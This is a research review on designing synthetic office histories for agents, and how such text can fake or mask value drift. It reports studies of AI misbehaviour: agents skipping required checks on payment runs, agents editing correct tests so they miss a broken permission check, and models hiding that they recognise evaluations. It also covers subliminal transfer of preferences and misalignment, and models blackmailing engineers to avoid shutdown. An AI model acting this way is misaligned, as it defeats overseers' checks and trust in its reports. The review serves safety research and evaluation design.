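The simplest way to use real data is to draw each user's attributes from statistics, which need to describe how the attributes occur together. If 20 per cent of a firm's staff are under 25 and 30 per cent are managers, drawing age and role independently makes 6 per cent of the synthetic staff managers under 25, even if the firm has none. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance. *MatrAIx* (2026), a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, handles this with explicit dependencies between attributes and rules about which values are compatible. A laboratory with good records can avoid the problem by copying a whole combination of attributes from one real user.

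Real documents provide details that statistics omit, such as what an accounts clerk complains about in the last week of a quarter. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from people's social media posts to reduce the inconsistencies and demographic bias of purely synthetic ones. These personas still reflect who posts and what they choose to share. Ge and colleagues objected to starting from existing examples because the variety of the output comes mainly from the examples and rarely goes far beyond them. That is a problem when generating a billion texts, but staying close to the examples is mostly an advantage for 200 office histories that should resemble real ones. Even then, a small set of documents will run out of new situations.

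### Asking for several answers at once

Other prompts increase diversity without a persona. Zhang and colleagues traced part of diversity collapse to raters' preference for typical text. They proposed verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. VentureBeat reproduced the instruction as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." A program can then pick an answer at random, weighted by those probabilities. In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request.

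The main benefit of verbalized sampling probably comes from writing the answers together, which lets the model avoid repeating earlier ones, and the probabilities may not help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that verbalized sampling did about the same as simply asking for all the answers in one reply, or worse. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o's coverage was 87.2 per cent with verbalized sampling and 92.8 per cent with the simpler request. For a small Llama model, the figures were 93.8 and 92.4 per cent.

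The laboratory can use this for events. It can ask for 40 different missed deadlines in one reply and give one to each history, instead of asking for a missed deadline 40 times.

Another prompting technique for diversity, listed in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), is to put a random string of characters in the prompt as a source of randomness. A laboratory that already picks its events with a random-number generator has less need for this.

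### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording a request can make a model's answers more varied. They wrote five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about time" and used them with 15 models and 12 topics, collecting 50 answers for each combination. In one alternative they added the word "creative", in another they asked for inspiration from an unexpected field, and in a third they told the model to think of the metaphor most models would produce and then avoid it. The largest effect came from telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

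This poet prompt raised the average effective rank within a model from 17.4 to 28.9 without a significant rise in the number of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues pooled all the models' answers, the prompt raised the effective rank even more, from 43.7 to 120.2. Longer answers don't explain the increase, since the prompt made answers about a quarter shorter.

Rewording reduced the most common idea's share from 48 to 34 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The answers it couldn't classify might contain many rare ideas or merely unusual wording. The safest conclusion is that rewording spreads out a model's answers and makes the most common idea less frequent, but doesn't clearly produce more ideas.

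Every request used the same persona, a poet, so the increase can't have come from using different characters. It probably came from the instruction to be startling and avoid clichés. That instruction would be harmful in an office history, where most messages should be unremarkable. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't test whether the answers were still good after the prompts were reworded.

### A seeding procedure for the office histories

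The laboratory can start by drawing facts about each synthetic user from outside the model, such as their job, firm size, working hours, regular tasks and number of conflicts. If it has 60 real histories, it can set 20 aside as a baseline and draw from the other 40, changing names and other identifying details. A program then draws each user's events at the rates in the real records, so two synthetic users with the same facts can still have different events.

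The persona can be short, such as "an accounts clerk in a firm of six, three years in the job, who works mornings", and doesn't need a model-written life story. If a user needs a history of disputes or a difficult manager, the laboratory should take that from a real document or add it deliberately, instead of relying on the model to invent enough hardship.

The program should also draw the length and form of each message from real messages, because the persona won't reliably determine them. One prompt might ask for a four-word fragment, and the next for a long request that ends with a question. These choices should depend on the user, so that someone who writes in fragments in January still does in June. After generation, a second program or a person can check that each message still contains the facts in its plan.

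Before writing all 200 histories, the laboratory can take 50 sets of facts and generate a short history from each in three ways: with the facts alone, with a short persona added, and with a page of model-written biography added. The events and message lengths should be the same in all three. Using the same 50 users makes a small difference between the three versions easier to detect, because differences between users can't cause it.

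It can then measure variety with self-repetition, the Vendi score and the effective number of labelled events, as before. Because the events are fixed in advance, the labels for this test should describe how each event unfolds, such as whether a quarrel ends in an apology, a compromise or silence.

The laboratory should measure tilt separately and compare the results with the real records. Useful measures include the share of messages that are negative, the share of quarrels in which the user was at fault, and the share of users who apologise. If users apologise after 20 per cent of real quarrels, but after 25, 35 and 60 per cent of synthetic ones as the amount of description increases, the biography is causing most of the tilt. The laboratory should then drop the biography even if it gives the highest diversity score, because an agent that reads the histories as its memory could respond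 to the extra apologies.

The laboratory should make these counts separately for each generating model. In Amidei and colleagues' study, 91 per cent of the people GPT-3.5 invented were women, compared with 26 per cent of GPT-4o's. An equal mixture of the two would be about 58 per cent women, which looks fairly balanced although neither model came close to that figure. Combined counts could look just as normal if one model wrote mostly apologetic users and another mostly stubborn ones.

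## False and hidden value drift in agents that read synthetic histories

In the office example, each copy of the agent under test reads its history as text, in a long prompt or a memory file, and then answers questions or carries out tasks. Its weights don't change. Anything in the text can influence what the agent does next, including features the laboratory never meant to test, such as how often users apologise.

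### What a measured change contains

A simple sum separates the possible causes:

measured change = E + T + L + N

- E is the effect that the same amount of real experience would have.
- T is the effect of the generator's shared tilt, meaning all the ways in which its histories as a group depart from real ones, including what they leave out.
- L is the effect of added length, since an agent may answer differently simply because it has more to read.
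- N is noise, from the random choice of tokens and from chance differences between histories.

The laboratory observes only the total of the four effects. Treating this total as a simple sum is a simplification, because the effects may interact. For example, a shared mood may have more influence in a longer history.

Suppose the laboratory scores each agent's candour from 0 to 100, and real conflict would not change the score. But in the synthetic histories, nearly every user who shouts at the agent turns out to be ill or grieving and asks it to be gentler. The agents soften their criticism, and the laboratory wrongly reports that conflict makes agents less candid.

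Now suppose real conflict would lower candour by 8 points, but in nearly every conflict the generator writes, the user ends by thanking the agent for its honesty. The thanks raise candour by about as much as the conflict lowers it, so the laboratory reports that conflict is harmless.

| | Tilt looks like drift | Tilt cancels drift |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of experience (E) | 0 | −8 |
| Effect of tilt (T) | −8 | +9 |
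| Effect of length (L) | −1 | −1 |
| Noise (N) | +1 | 0 |
| Measured change | −8 | 0 |

More histories would reduce only N. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between 200 agents with histories and 200 without has a standard error of 1.5 points. The false drop of 8 points is more than five times as large, so it would be statistically significant. Ten times as many agents would cut the standard error to about 0.5 points but leave the tilt unchanged.

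Comparing the conflict histories with neutral ones of the same length removes L and any tilt that both kinds share. But neutral histories contain no quarrels, so the comparison can't correct for a tilt in how quarrels end, and the error would remain in both invented cases.

### How memories change behaviour

Dabas and colleagues compared three conditions to separate some of these effects. Each agent had to make one tool call for a professional task. It received either no memories about the user's habits, five or six neutral ones, or five or six that shared a bias such as impatience or thrift. The neutral memories matched the biased ones in structure, length and detail. In one scenario, the agent had to merge a large product catalogue and could check the data quickly or comprehensively. The biased memories described habits, such as skimming novels, that did not justify a less thorough check.

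The researchers then calculated the share of each task's critical settings that changed from the value chosen without memories to a worse one. Across eight models, the average share ranged from 5 to 12 per cent with neutral memories and from 38 to 83 per cent with biased ones. The neutral figure estimates the effect of adding any text of that kind, and the difference between the two figures estimates the additional effect of the bias.

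These rates are a worst case because a model revised each scenario over four attempts to make the drift as large as possible. The results show how far memories can shift an agent's values, but not how often ordinary memories do so.

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) started from more ordinary interactions in *The Memory Trap*. During a routine chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, a scripted user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agent wrote itself a note, and the researchers loaded that note into a new session with a high-stakes task, such as a payment run that needed checking. With no memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1 per cent of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81 per cent and Opus in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the type of task.

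A simpler explanation than the agent becoming reckless is that it applied one user's preference too widely, because most of the notes turned a single request into a standing rule. The behaviour is dangerous either way, but deleting the note might end it, which would be odd if the agent's values had changed.

Text can also change an agent's opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on a subject, had them debate or read about it, and asked again. They also tested behaviour by giving the models tools whose use implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. After another model tried to persuade it for ten rounds, GPT-5 changed its stated position in up to 72.7 per cent of cases and its behaviour in 43.3 per cent. Reading had a smaller effect. GPT-5 changed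 its stated position on 13.5 per cent of political questions, and Grok 4, the most affected of six models, on 27.2 per cent.

Those rates compare answers before and after the activity, so they combine the effect of the arguments with any effect of length and any random switching between answers. In debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its behaviour more often than its stated position (40.0 per cent against 24.9), so a laboratory that used only a questionnaire could miss much of the change.

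*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) shows how easily a large change in text can look like an effect of memory. In an April 2026 pilot, two small models gave advice on ten security problems, such as when to disclose a breach. Each model started with a short self-description that emphasised uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that emphasised directness, then added 50 short technical questions and answers as a memory, and finally restored the original description but kept the memory.

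He measured edit distance, roughly the share of characters that must change to turn one reply into another. With the new description and no memory, the two models' replies were already 0.77 and 0.73 away from the originals. Adding the memory raised these figures only to 0.83 and 0.75. Most of the distance was therefore not due to memory, which a test of the final version alone would not have shown. Memory had a larger effect on embedding distance, which rose from 0.153 to 0.196 for one model and from 0.130 to 0.184 for the other.

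Restoring the original description barely reduced the edit distance, which was still 0.76 and 0.72. That could mean the memory had a lasting effect, or that any change of context produces a different reply. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't distinguish these explanations, and plans a larger study that includes filler text of matched length. The pilot also didn't measure how much replies ordinarily vary, because it compared each original reply with itself, which gives a distance of zero. The same advice worded differently could easily have an edit distance of 0.7.

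### The same events in different text

These experiments vary what a memory contains, how long it is, or whether the agent has one. None compares a narrow set of histories with a varied one while holding the events fixed, so the link between narrow histories and measured drift is still an inference.

The nearest evidence comes from another experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which agents repaired software tests. In up to ten sessions, the code was correct and the test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. Later, the test was correct and had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave strangers administrator rights.

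When Sonnet 5 had its own notes from ten sessions, it altered the correct test in 82.3 per cent of cases so that the test no longer caught the defect. With full transcripts of the same sessions, it did so in 0.8 per cent of cases, compared with 3.2 per cent without memory. The notes and transcripts covered identical events, so the form of the record accounted for nearly all of the difference between them.

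A note is much shorter than a transcript and usually contains an explicit rule, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The early sessions are also narrow, like a collapsed corpus, because the right answer in every one was to update the test. Agents that had also seen failing tests that were correct might have written a more limited rule. This is plausible but untested, because the experiment varied the number of sessions and not the mix of lessons in them.

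### How a history can create false drift

A generator can probably bias the result most easily by giving its histories a shared mood. Liang and colleagues had some users describe a painful event, such as losing a pet, and ask for kindness. Others described a setback caused by feedback that had let errors through, and complained that they had been reassured instead of corrected. After writing notes on the first kind of conversation, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55 per cent of pairs, up from 21 per cent without memory. After the second kind, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent.

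A corpus full of fragile users and one full of demanding users could shift an agent's measured candour in opposite directions, even if both contained the same number of quarrels. Such differences between corpora can arise without anyone planning them. In the simulated elections, the details that models added to personas were enough to shift the vote.

False drift also comes from ending every episode with a moral, like the diary writers' repeated resolutions to be more patient. A real worker may draw no lesson from a quarrel, or draw one months later. If the generator writes the lesson into the history, the agent can follow it as a rule without any experience of conflict. The large difference between notes and transcripts in some of Liang and colleagues' tests suggests that explicit rules can influence an agent much more than the events behind them.

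The agent may also add its own morals if it keeps notes. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in a simulated desert where they needed water to survive. Each agent had a fixed profile of its values and moral boundaries, and a copy that it could revise when it reflected on its memories. Over nine runs, the agents added 111 boundaries, 27 of which concerned self-deception (for example, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy").

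The experiment does not show that hardship made the agents more honest with themselves. Ng and colleagues point out that the prompt showed agents both profiles and asked whether they had changed, which may have encouraged them to describe moral growth. The desert setting or the model's post-training could have had the same effect, and the experiment had no comparison group without personas. They also caution that a revised self-description is not evidence of changed values. In one run, the seven most ruthless characters gained a net nine boundaries, but their net gain in boundaries that protected other people was one.

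Wording shared between the history and the test can also produce false drift. If synthetic users keep asking for "quick" answers and the test offers a "quick" option, the agent may choose it because the word is familiar. To check for this, Dabas and colleagues paired each set of biased memories with a different scenario that involved the same bias but shared none of the relevant words. The effect remained at 85 per cent of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent in GPT-5.4. In a separate check on a Llama model, replacing the overlapping words with synonyms reduced the excess of harmful changes from 0.331 to 0.237.

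Drift therefore didn't require shared words, but they made it larger, and for GPT-5.4 removing them cut the effect by more than half. Some of that drop may have another cause, since the researchers had developed each set of memories for its original scenario. The laboratory can reduce the problem by writing its test separately, keeping the test questions from the generator, and searching the histories for the test's distinctive words.

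The agent may also imitate the style of what it reads. The memory in Tallam's study consisted of brief technical answers unrelated to the security tasks. Adding it while keeping the original self-description shortened GPT-4o mini's average reply from 1,580 characters to 575, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 1,726 to 1,143. A shorter reply has less room for warnings and doubts. If the laboratory scores candour by counting the problems an agent points out, terse histories could lower the score without making the agent less willing to criticise.

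The opposite could happen with a generator that writes long, tactful messages. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026), which tests how agents track users' opinions, uses a generator from a different model family than the agent's. This keeps the agent from reading its own family's style, but the agent could still imitate the other family's style.

### How a history can hide real drift

A generator can hide a real effect by leaving out the event that causes it. Suppose one real user in ten threatens to replace the agent, and the threat lowers that agent's candour by 30 points. Average candour then falls by 3 points across the real histories but stays the same across synthetic histories that never include the threat. Leaving out mundane events could also hide drift if a habit forms through dozens of small rebuffs instead of one crisis.

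In the test-repair experiment, Sonnet 4.6 hid the later defect in 52 per cent of cases with one early session in memory, compared with 11 per cent without memory. Dabas and colleagues found that biasing only a small fraction of an agent's memories could produce nearly the maximum drift. Neither result concerns office conflict, but both suggest that an event can change what an agent does even if it is rare in the agent's history.

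The histories may also include the right kinds of events but vary them too little. If an agent's behaviour changes only after a long quarrel, and the generator ends every quarrel after three messages, the experiment will miss the change. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of persuasive conversations from two rounds to ten, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed their stated positions early, but their behaviour changed much more as the conversations grew longer. Testing only short conversations would have made the models' behaviour look more stable than it was.

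A wide range of histories can also hide drift if the laboratory reports only an average. Requests for kindness and complaints about lax feedback pushed the agents' judgements in opposite directions. If half of the histories raise a candour score by 20 points and the other half lower it by 20, the average stays the same even though every agent has changed. The change would show in the spread of the scores.

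Tidy endings are another likely cause of hidden drift. In the overwork experiment, the shift may have come from the repeated, unexplained rejections. A generator asked to write such a history might well explain each rejection and end with an apology, so an agent reading it might not shift.

Quality filters can have the same result. Myakala and colleagues discard and replace any synthetic record with an impossible sequence of beliefs, such as a user who holds contradictory positions within one session. This suits their purpose, because they deliberately include contradictions between sessions. In an office history, the same filter could delete a user who demands blunt feedback and complains about bluntness ten minutes later, though an agent might learn a good deal from that user. The effect of tidy endings on values is still an inference, because these studies did not compare resolved quarrels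 with unresolved ones.

### When the agent suspects a test

An agent that recognises a history as invented may act as it would in a test rather than at work. If it becomes more careful, the results could fail to show a real change in its behaviour.

Agents don't always reveal such suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK government tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. More broadly, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its tests of models before release, several of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening. Monitors typically review an agent's actions and written reasoning,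 so a laboratory that searches the reasoning for words such as "test" could find very few and wrongly conclude that its histories were convincing.

It is less clear whether models recognise tests by their synthetic style. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied audits in which one model invents a situation, plays the user and simulates the results of tool calls. Another copy of the audited model read a transcript of the audit and one of real use, then judged which was more realistic. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the real one in 86 per cent of pairs, Sonnet 4.6 in 90 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 98 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 99 per cent.

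The audits were designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, so they differed from real use in subject as well as style. A model that can pick out the invented transcript when asked may not notice it unprompted. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the comparison as close to an upper limit on awareness, and unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower limit.

*OSynth* (2026) tested synthetic meeting transcripts on people who work in meeting transcription. Those who correctly identified a synthetic excerpt mentioned overly explicit agendas, clean changes of topic and almost no overlapping speech. Synthetic histories are tidy in the same ways. But GPT-5.4 missed most of the synthetic transcripts when it judged 100 complete ones, half of them synthetic, one at a time. It called 91 real and caught only 18 per cent of the synthetic ones.

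The two results are compatible because a model that compares two transcripts has to choose one, while a model that reads a single transcript can call it real by default, as GPT-5.4 usually did. The single-transcript task is closer to a drift experiment, where the agent also reads one history at a time. But the agent isn't asked whether the history is real, and a values test right after a quarrel may look more suspicious than anything in the history's prose.

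Making a situation more believable can change an agent's behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the audited model criticise each of the auditor's actions and pick the most realistic version. Sonnet 4.6 then ranked the audit as more realistic than real use in 26 per cent of pairs, up from 10 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 also complied more often with harmful requests that were part of routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better by the audit's measure, mainly because it took fewer drastic steps such as emailing a regulator.

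Suspicion isn't the only possible reason for these changes. The revised audits were also longer, more gradual and less blunt, so the models were responding to different events. Making an audit more realistic sometimes made it less suited to its purpose. Only about 9 per cent of GPT-5.5's criticisms related to the audit's specific aim, compared with 49 per cent of Opus 4.8's. A laboratory that asks a model to make its histories more believable could therefore lose the events it wanted to test, such as shouting.

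Suspicion can also create false drift if it differs between the groups. Conflict histories may look more staged than neutral ones, because a dramatic quarrel is harder to write convincingly than a request to move a meeting. To check, the laboratory can test separate copies of the agent on pairs of real and synthetic histories matched for job and length, some with conflict and some without. If the copies identify the synthetic history in 90 per cent of the conflict pairs and 60 per cent of the neutral ones, a difference in candour between the two groups could come from suspicion instead of conflict.

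## False and hidden value drift in agents trained on synthetic text

A laboratory can also train the agent under test on synthetic histories instead of giving it the histories to read. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so the effects remain after the histories are gone and can extend to tasks unrelated to office quarrels. Similarity between histories also becomes a bigger problem, because the model most easily learns what all the documents have in common.

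### Why shared features are easy to learn

During training, the model is shown a passage and its weights are adjusted slightly to make each actual next token more probable. These adjustments are meant to reduce the loss, a score that is high when the model gives the right token a low probability. Learning a feature that all the histories share reduces the loss on every one of them, while learning a detail of one user's life reduces it only on that user's history.

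Suppose each of the 200 office histories pushes the weights partly in a direction shared by all of them and partly in a direction of its own. If both parts are equally strong and the individual directions are unrelated, the shared pushes add up to 200 times the strength of one, while the individual pushes partly cancel and add up to only about 14 times (the square root of 200). Real training is more complicated, because a push weakens once the model has learned the feature behind it. But the arithmetic shows why an apology after every quarrel could affect the weights more than the details of any one quarrel.

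### Traces of narrow training

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues looked for such effects in 33 models that researchers had trained to have known properties. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was trained to prefer cats. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

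As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model as it was before and after the narrow training, and compared the activations in the middle layer:

δ = activations after training − activations before training

They averaged δ over all the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. If the training had affected only questions about cakes, the average difference on random text should contain no sign of cakes.

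To interpret δ, they inserted it into the model at a point where the model would name whatever the activations represented, and examined the 20 most likely tokens. Of these, 20 to 80 per cent were related to the training topic. They also added a magnified δ to the trained model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained to favour cats began writing about a "cozy cat coffee", and a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

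Researchers who know what a model was trained for can easily see that purpose in a list of words, so Minder and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5 try to identify it. With these results and up to five questions to each model, the agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the models. Without the results, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. An ordinary questionnaire could therefore miss most of these traces.

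Training on a moderately wide field left weaker traces, and broad chat training left few or none. The traces show that the subject and format of narrow training text can affect how a model processes unrelated text, but they don't amount to changed values. The effect may also be too weak to notice in the model's answers.

### Overfitting and mixing in unrelated text

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, or learning features of the training examples that don't apply elsewhere. To test this, they reset the part of the trained model's activations that lay along δ to its value in the original model. This raised the loss on the training text in all three models they tested, so that part had been helping the models predict it. On unrelated text, the reset lowered the loss in two of the three, so that part had been hurting their predictions. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the loss rose slightly,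 but resetting other directions had a similar effect.

If the traces arise because the training documents are all alike, adding different documents should weaken them. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 training documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts, for ratios of 1:0.1 to 1:2. Even the smallest addition weakened the traces considerably. At 1:1, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, where 2 means naming only the core topic. At 1:2, adding δ no longer made the answers noticeably closer to the training text, although some related tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

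The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well. This effect was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces had fallen to the normal level at 1:0.1, and much smaller in the other two models. Training on fewer documents similarly impaired learning. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the intended property, but they can't rule out other side effects.

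The office experiment is meant to measure how conflict affects the agent. Mixing in unrelated text would weaken both that effect and the habits the agent picks up from the generator. If a drop in candour shrank from 8 points to 3 after mixing, the laboratory couldn't tell how much of the 5-point difference had been due to conflict.

Varying the histories should be more selective than diluting them, because it would break up the shared phrases and endings but keep the conflict. This is an inference, since the experiment diluted the documents without varying them. The histories would also still all be about conflict, so the agent might start mentioning quarrels in unrelated tasks.

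### Preferences carried by numbers

A shared feature doesn't have to be visible to a reader. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model picks up a preference from a teacher model's text even though the text has nothing to do with that preference. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue number sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
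2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train the student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more than it did before. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that students in the original work also inherited misaligned behaviour from numbers, computer code and written reasoning.

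Cloud and colleagues proposed that this happens because teacher and student start from the same weights, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers makes the student more like the teacher in other ways too. Morgulis and Hewitt describe another explanation in *Subliminal Steering* (2026). At some points in a sequence, several numbers are almost equally likely, and the instruction about cats influences which one the teacher picks. Over thousands of sequences, those choices could form a pattern that the student learns.

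### How general is subliminal learning?

Many experiments use LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Here W₀ is an original table of weights, B and A are two much smaller tables, and α scales the change. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the weights. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-8 adapter adjusts 64,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning adjusts all 16 million.

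Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 number sequences and found that the effect depended on the rank. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both preferences weakened at higher ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning.

The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, also affected the results. When Qwen's usual system prompt was used in both training and testing, a student at rank 32 mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers, up from 8.9 per cent before training. When the prompt was left out of testing, the student mentioned them in only 12.9 per cent. For the cat and eagle preferences, most of the effect remained when the researchers switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

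Later experiments contradict the claim that subliminal learning requires an adapter. Feng's *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (July 2026) reported tests on the same Qwen model with a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment) for each rank. With 10,000 examples, the preference still did not transfer under full fine-tuning. With up to a million, it transferred under full fine-tuning and at every rank. Morgulis and Hewitt had already found transfer under full fine-tuning in several models, including Llama and Phi, when they gave the teacher its preference by altering its activations instead of its prompt.

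The importance of a matching prompt has held up better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that adding the same random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt in training and testing strengthened subliminal learning, even in Llama models that had previously shown little of it.

Sharing the same starting weights makes transfer stronger, but it isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common. They compared each student's preference with those of control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model:

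| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

They also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher had used. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in three small Pythia models, which means that much of the signal in those models was how often each number appeared. In OLMo models, it preserved only 5 to 36 per cent.

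These models were mostly small base models, and the preferences were mainly for animals. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Transfer between different models is possible, but these results don't establish how strong it would be in a large office agent.

### When the generator and the agent are the same model

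Without special instructions, a generator has no unusual preference to pass on to a copy of itself, so the risk comes from the instructions. If the laboratory tells the generator to write as a resentful user in the conflict histories and as a contented user in the neutral ones, the resentment could affect small choices of wording throughout the conflict histories, even in requests to move a meeting.

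An agent built on the same model might pick up some of that attitude from messages that contain no quarrel. The laboratory would see a difference between the conflict and neutral groups and attribute it to conflict. No study here tested this with synthetic histories, but the number experiments make it a reasonable concern.

Using a generator from another family should reduce the risk but not remove it. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin from one model family to another. Natural sentences can carry more information than numbers, so deleting every message that mentions a quarrel might not remove all signs of resentment.

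Training on its own text may also change a model too little. Schaffelder and Gatt measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. Llama 3.1 8B's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on other models' answers and 7.04 on human ones. An agent has less to learn from text it can already predict, so real office messages might change it more than synthetic messages from the same model.

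### How varied training data affects results

Schaffelder and Gatt trained Llama models on answers to the same questions from one model, four models, or people. They measured the perplexity of the trained models' new answers under the original Llama, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. The small model's answers scored 1.30 before training, 1.26 after training on answers from one model, 1.38 after training on answers from four, and 2.68 after training on human answers. Models trained on answers from four models also predicted human text better than those trained on answers from one.

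Training on varied sources had mixed effects on safety. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the models harmful requests written to get past their safeguards, and counted answers that were both harmful and well written. Training on a single source was especially risky when the generating models were small, but when they were large, training the 70-billion-parameter Llama on several sources produced more dangerous answers. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that answers from several models may teach conflicting rules about what to refuse.

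The training text also changed whose writing the models preferred. When the small Llama judged pairs of news summaries, its bias towards its own summaries was 0.258 before training, where 0 means no preference. The bias fell to 0.193 after training on one source, 0.159 after training on several, and −0.013 after training on human answers. None of this text was written to change the model's preferences, so a similar shift after training on conflict histories might have nothing to do with conflict.

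Schaffelder and Gatt point out that using several generators also mixes their styles and safety training, so they can't attribute the results to diversity alone. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) controlled diversity more directly, creating seven levels of it by changing the number of story topics or the share of paraphrased questions. They then tested how well models trained on this data predicted real examples.

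More diverse data generally helped, but none of the generated datasets worked as well as real data of about the same size. In the story task, the most varied generated set was more diverse than the real stories but gave worse results, probably because its stories differed from real ones in other ways, including length. When real examples were scarce, adding moderately varied generated questions and answers improved the models, but adding generated stories gradually made them worse.

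Variety can also make a hidden preference easier to learn. Feng found that a student model learned a preference for cats better from 25,800 different number sequences shown twice than from 10,000 sequences repeated up to 40 times. Many different examples may help a model identify what they have in common. Varied histories that all end in an apology could therefore be more effective than 200 near-copies at teaching a model to apologize. This too is an inference, because Feng's experiment used number sequences.

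### Repeated training on model output

An agent that keeps learning from its conversations trains partly on its own replies, so each version writes some of the next version's training text. Guo and colleagues ran an extreme version of this process for six rounds of training. They cite earlier work in which keeping the data from all previous rounds slowed the damage but didn't prevent it.

Zhu and colleagues cite conflicting results. In one study, models avoided collapse when each generation trained on accumulated real and generated data. In another, generated text caused collapse even when it made up 1 per cent of the training data.

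If an agent warns a user about a serious risk in 1 per cent of histories, a set of 200 histories has about a 13 per cent chance of containing no such warning. When that happens, the next version of the agent trains on text without any such warnings and may give them even less often. After several rounds, the warnings could disappear without any user ever having discouraged them, and a test would show a loss of candour.

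### How far trained behaviour spreads

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, also misbehaves in unrelated conversations. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could partly predict where this would happen. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. After training, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

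The same content had less effect in a different format. When the researchers rewrote medical advice as computer code, for example, the rate of misaligned answers fell. Across all models and datasets they tested, changing the format cut the rate by 52.5 per cent on average.

Askin and colleagues trained each model on bad answers in one of 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or summaries of financial text, then tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to a different task in the same subject. If the office histories mostly show the agent reviewing documents, value drift might appear when it reviews a school essay but not when it schedules a meeting for the same users.

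These two experiments used tests that differed from the training data, but didn't compare narrow training data with varied data. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. It followed up on tests in which AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training on invented cases like the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But according to Anthropic's post on the work, the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

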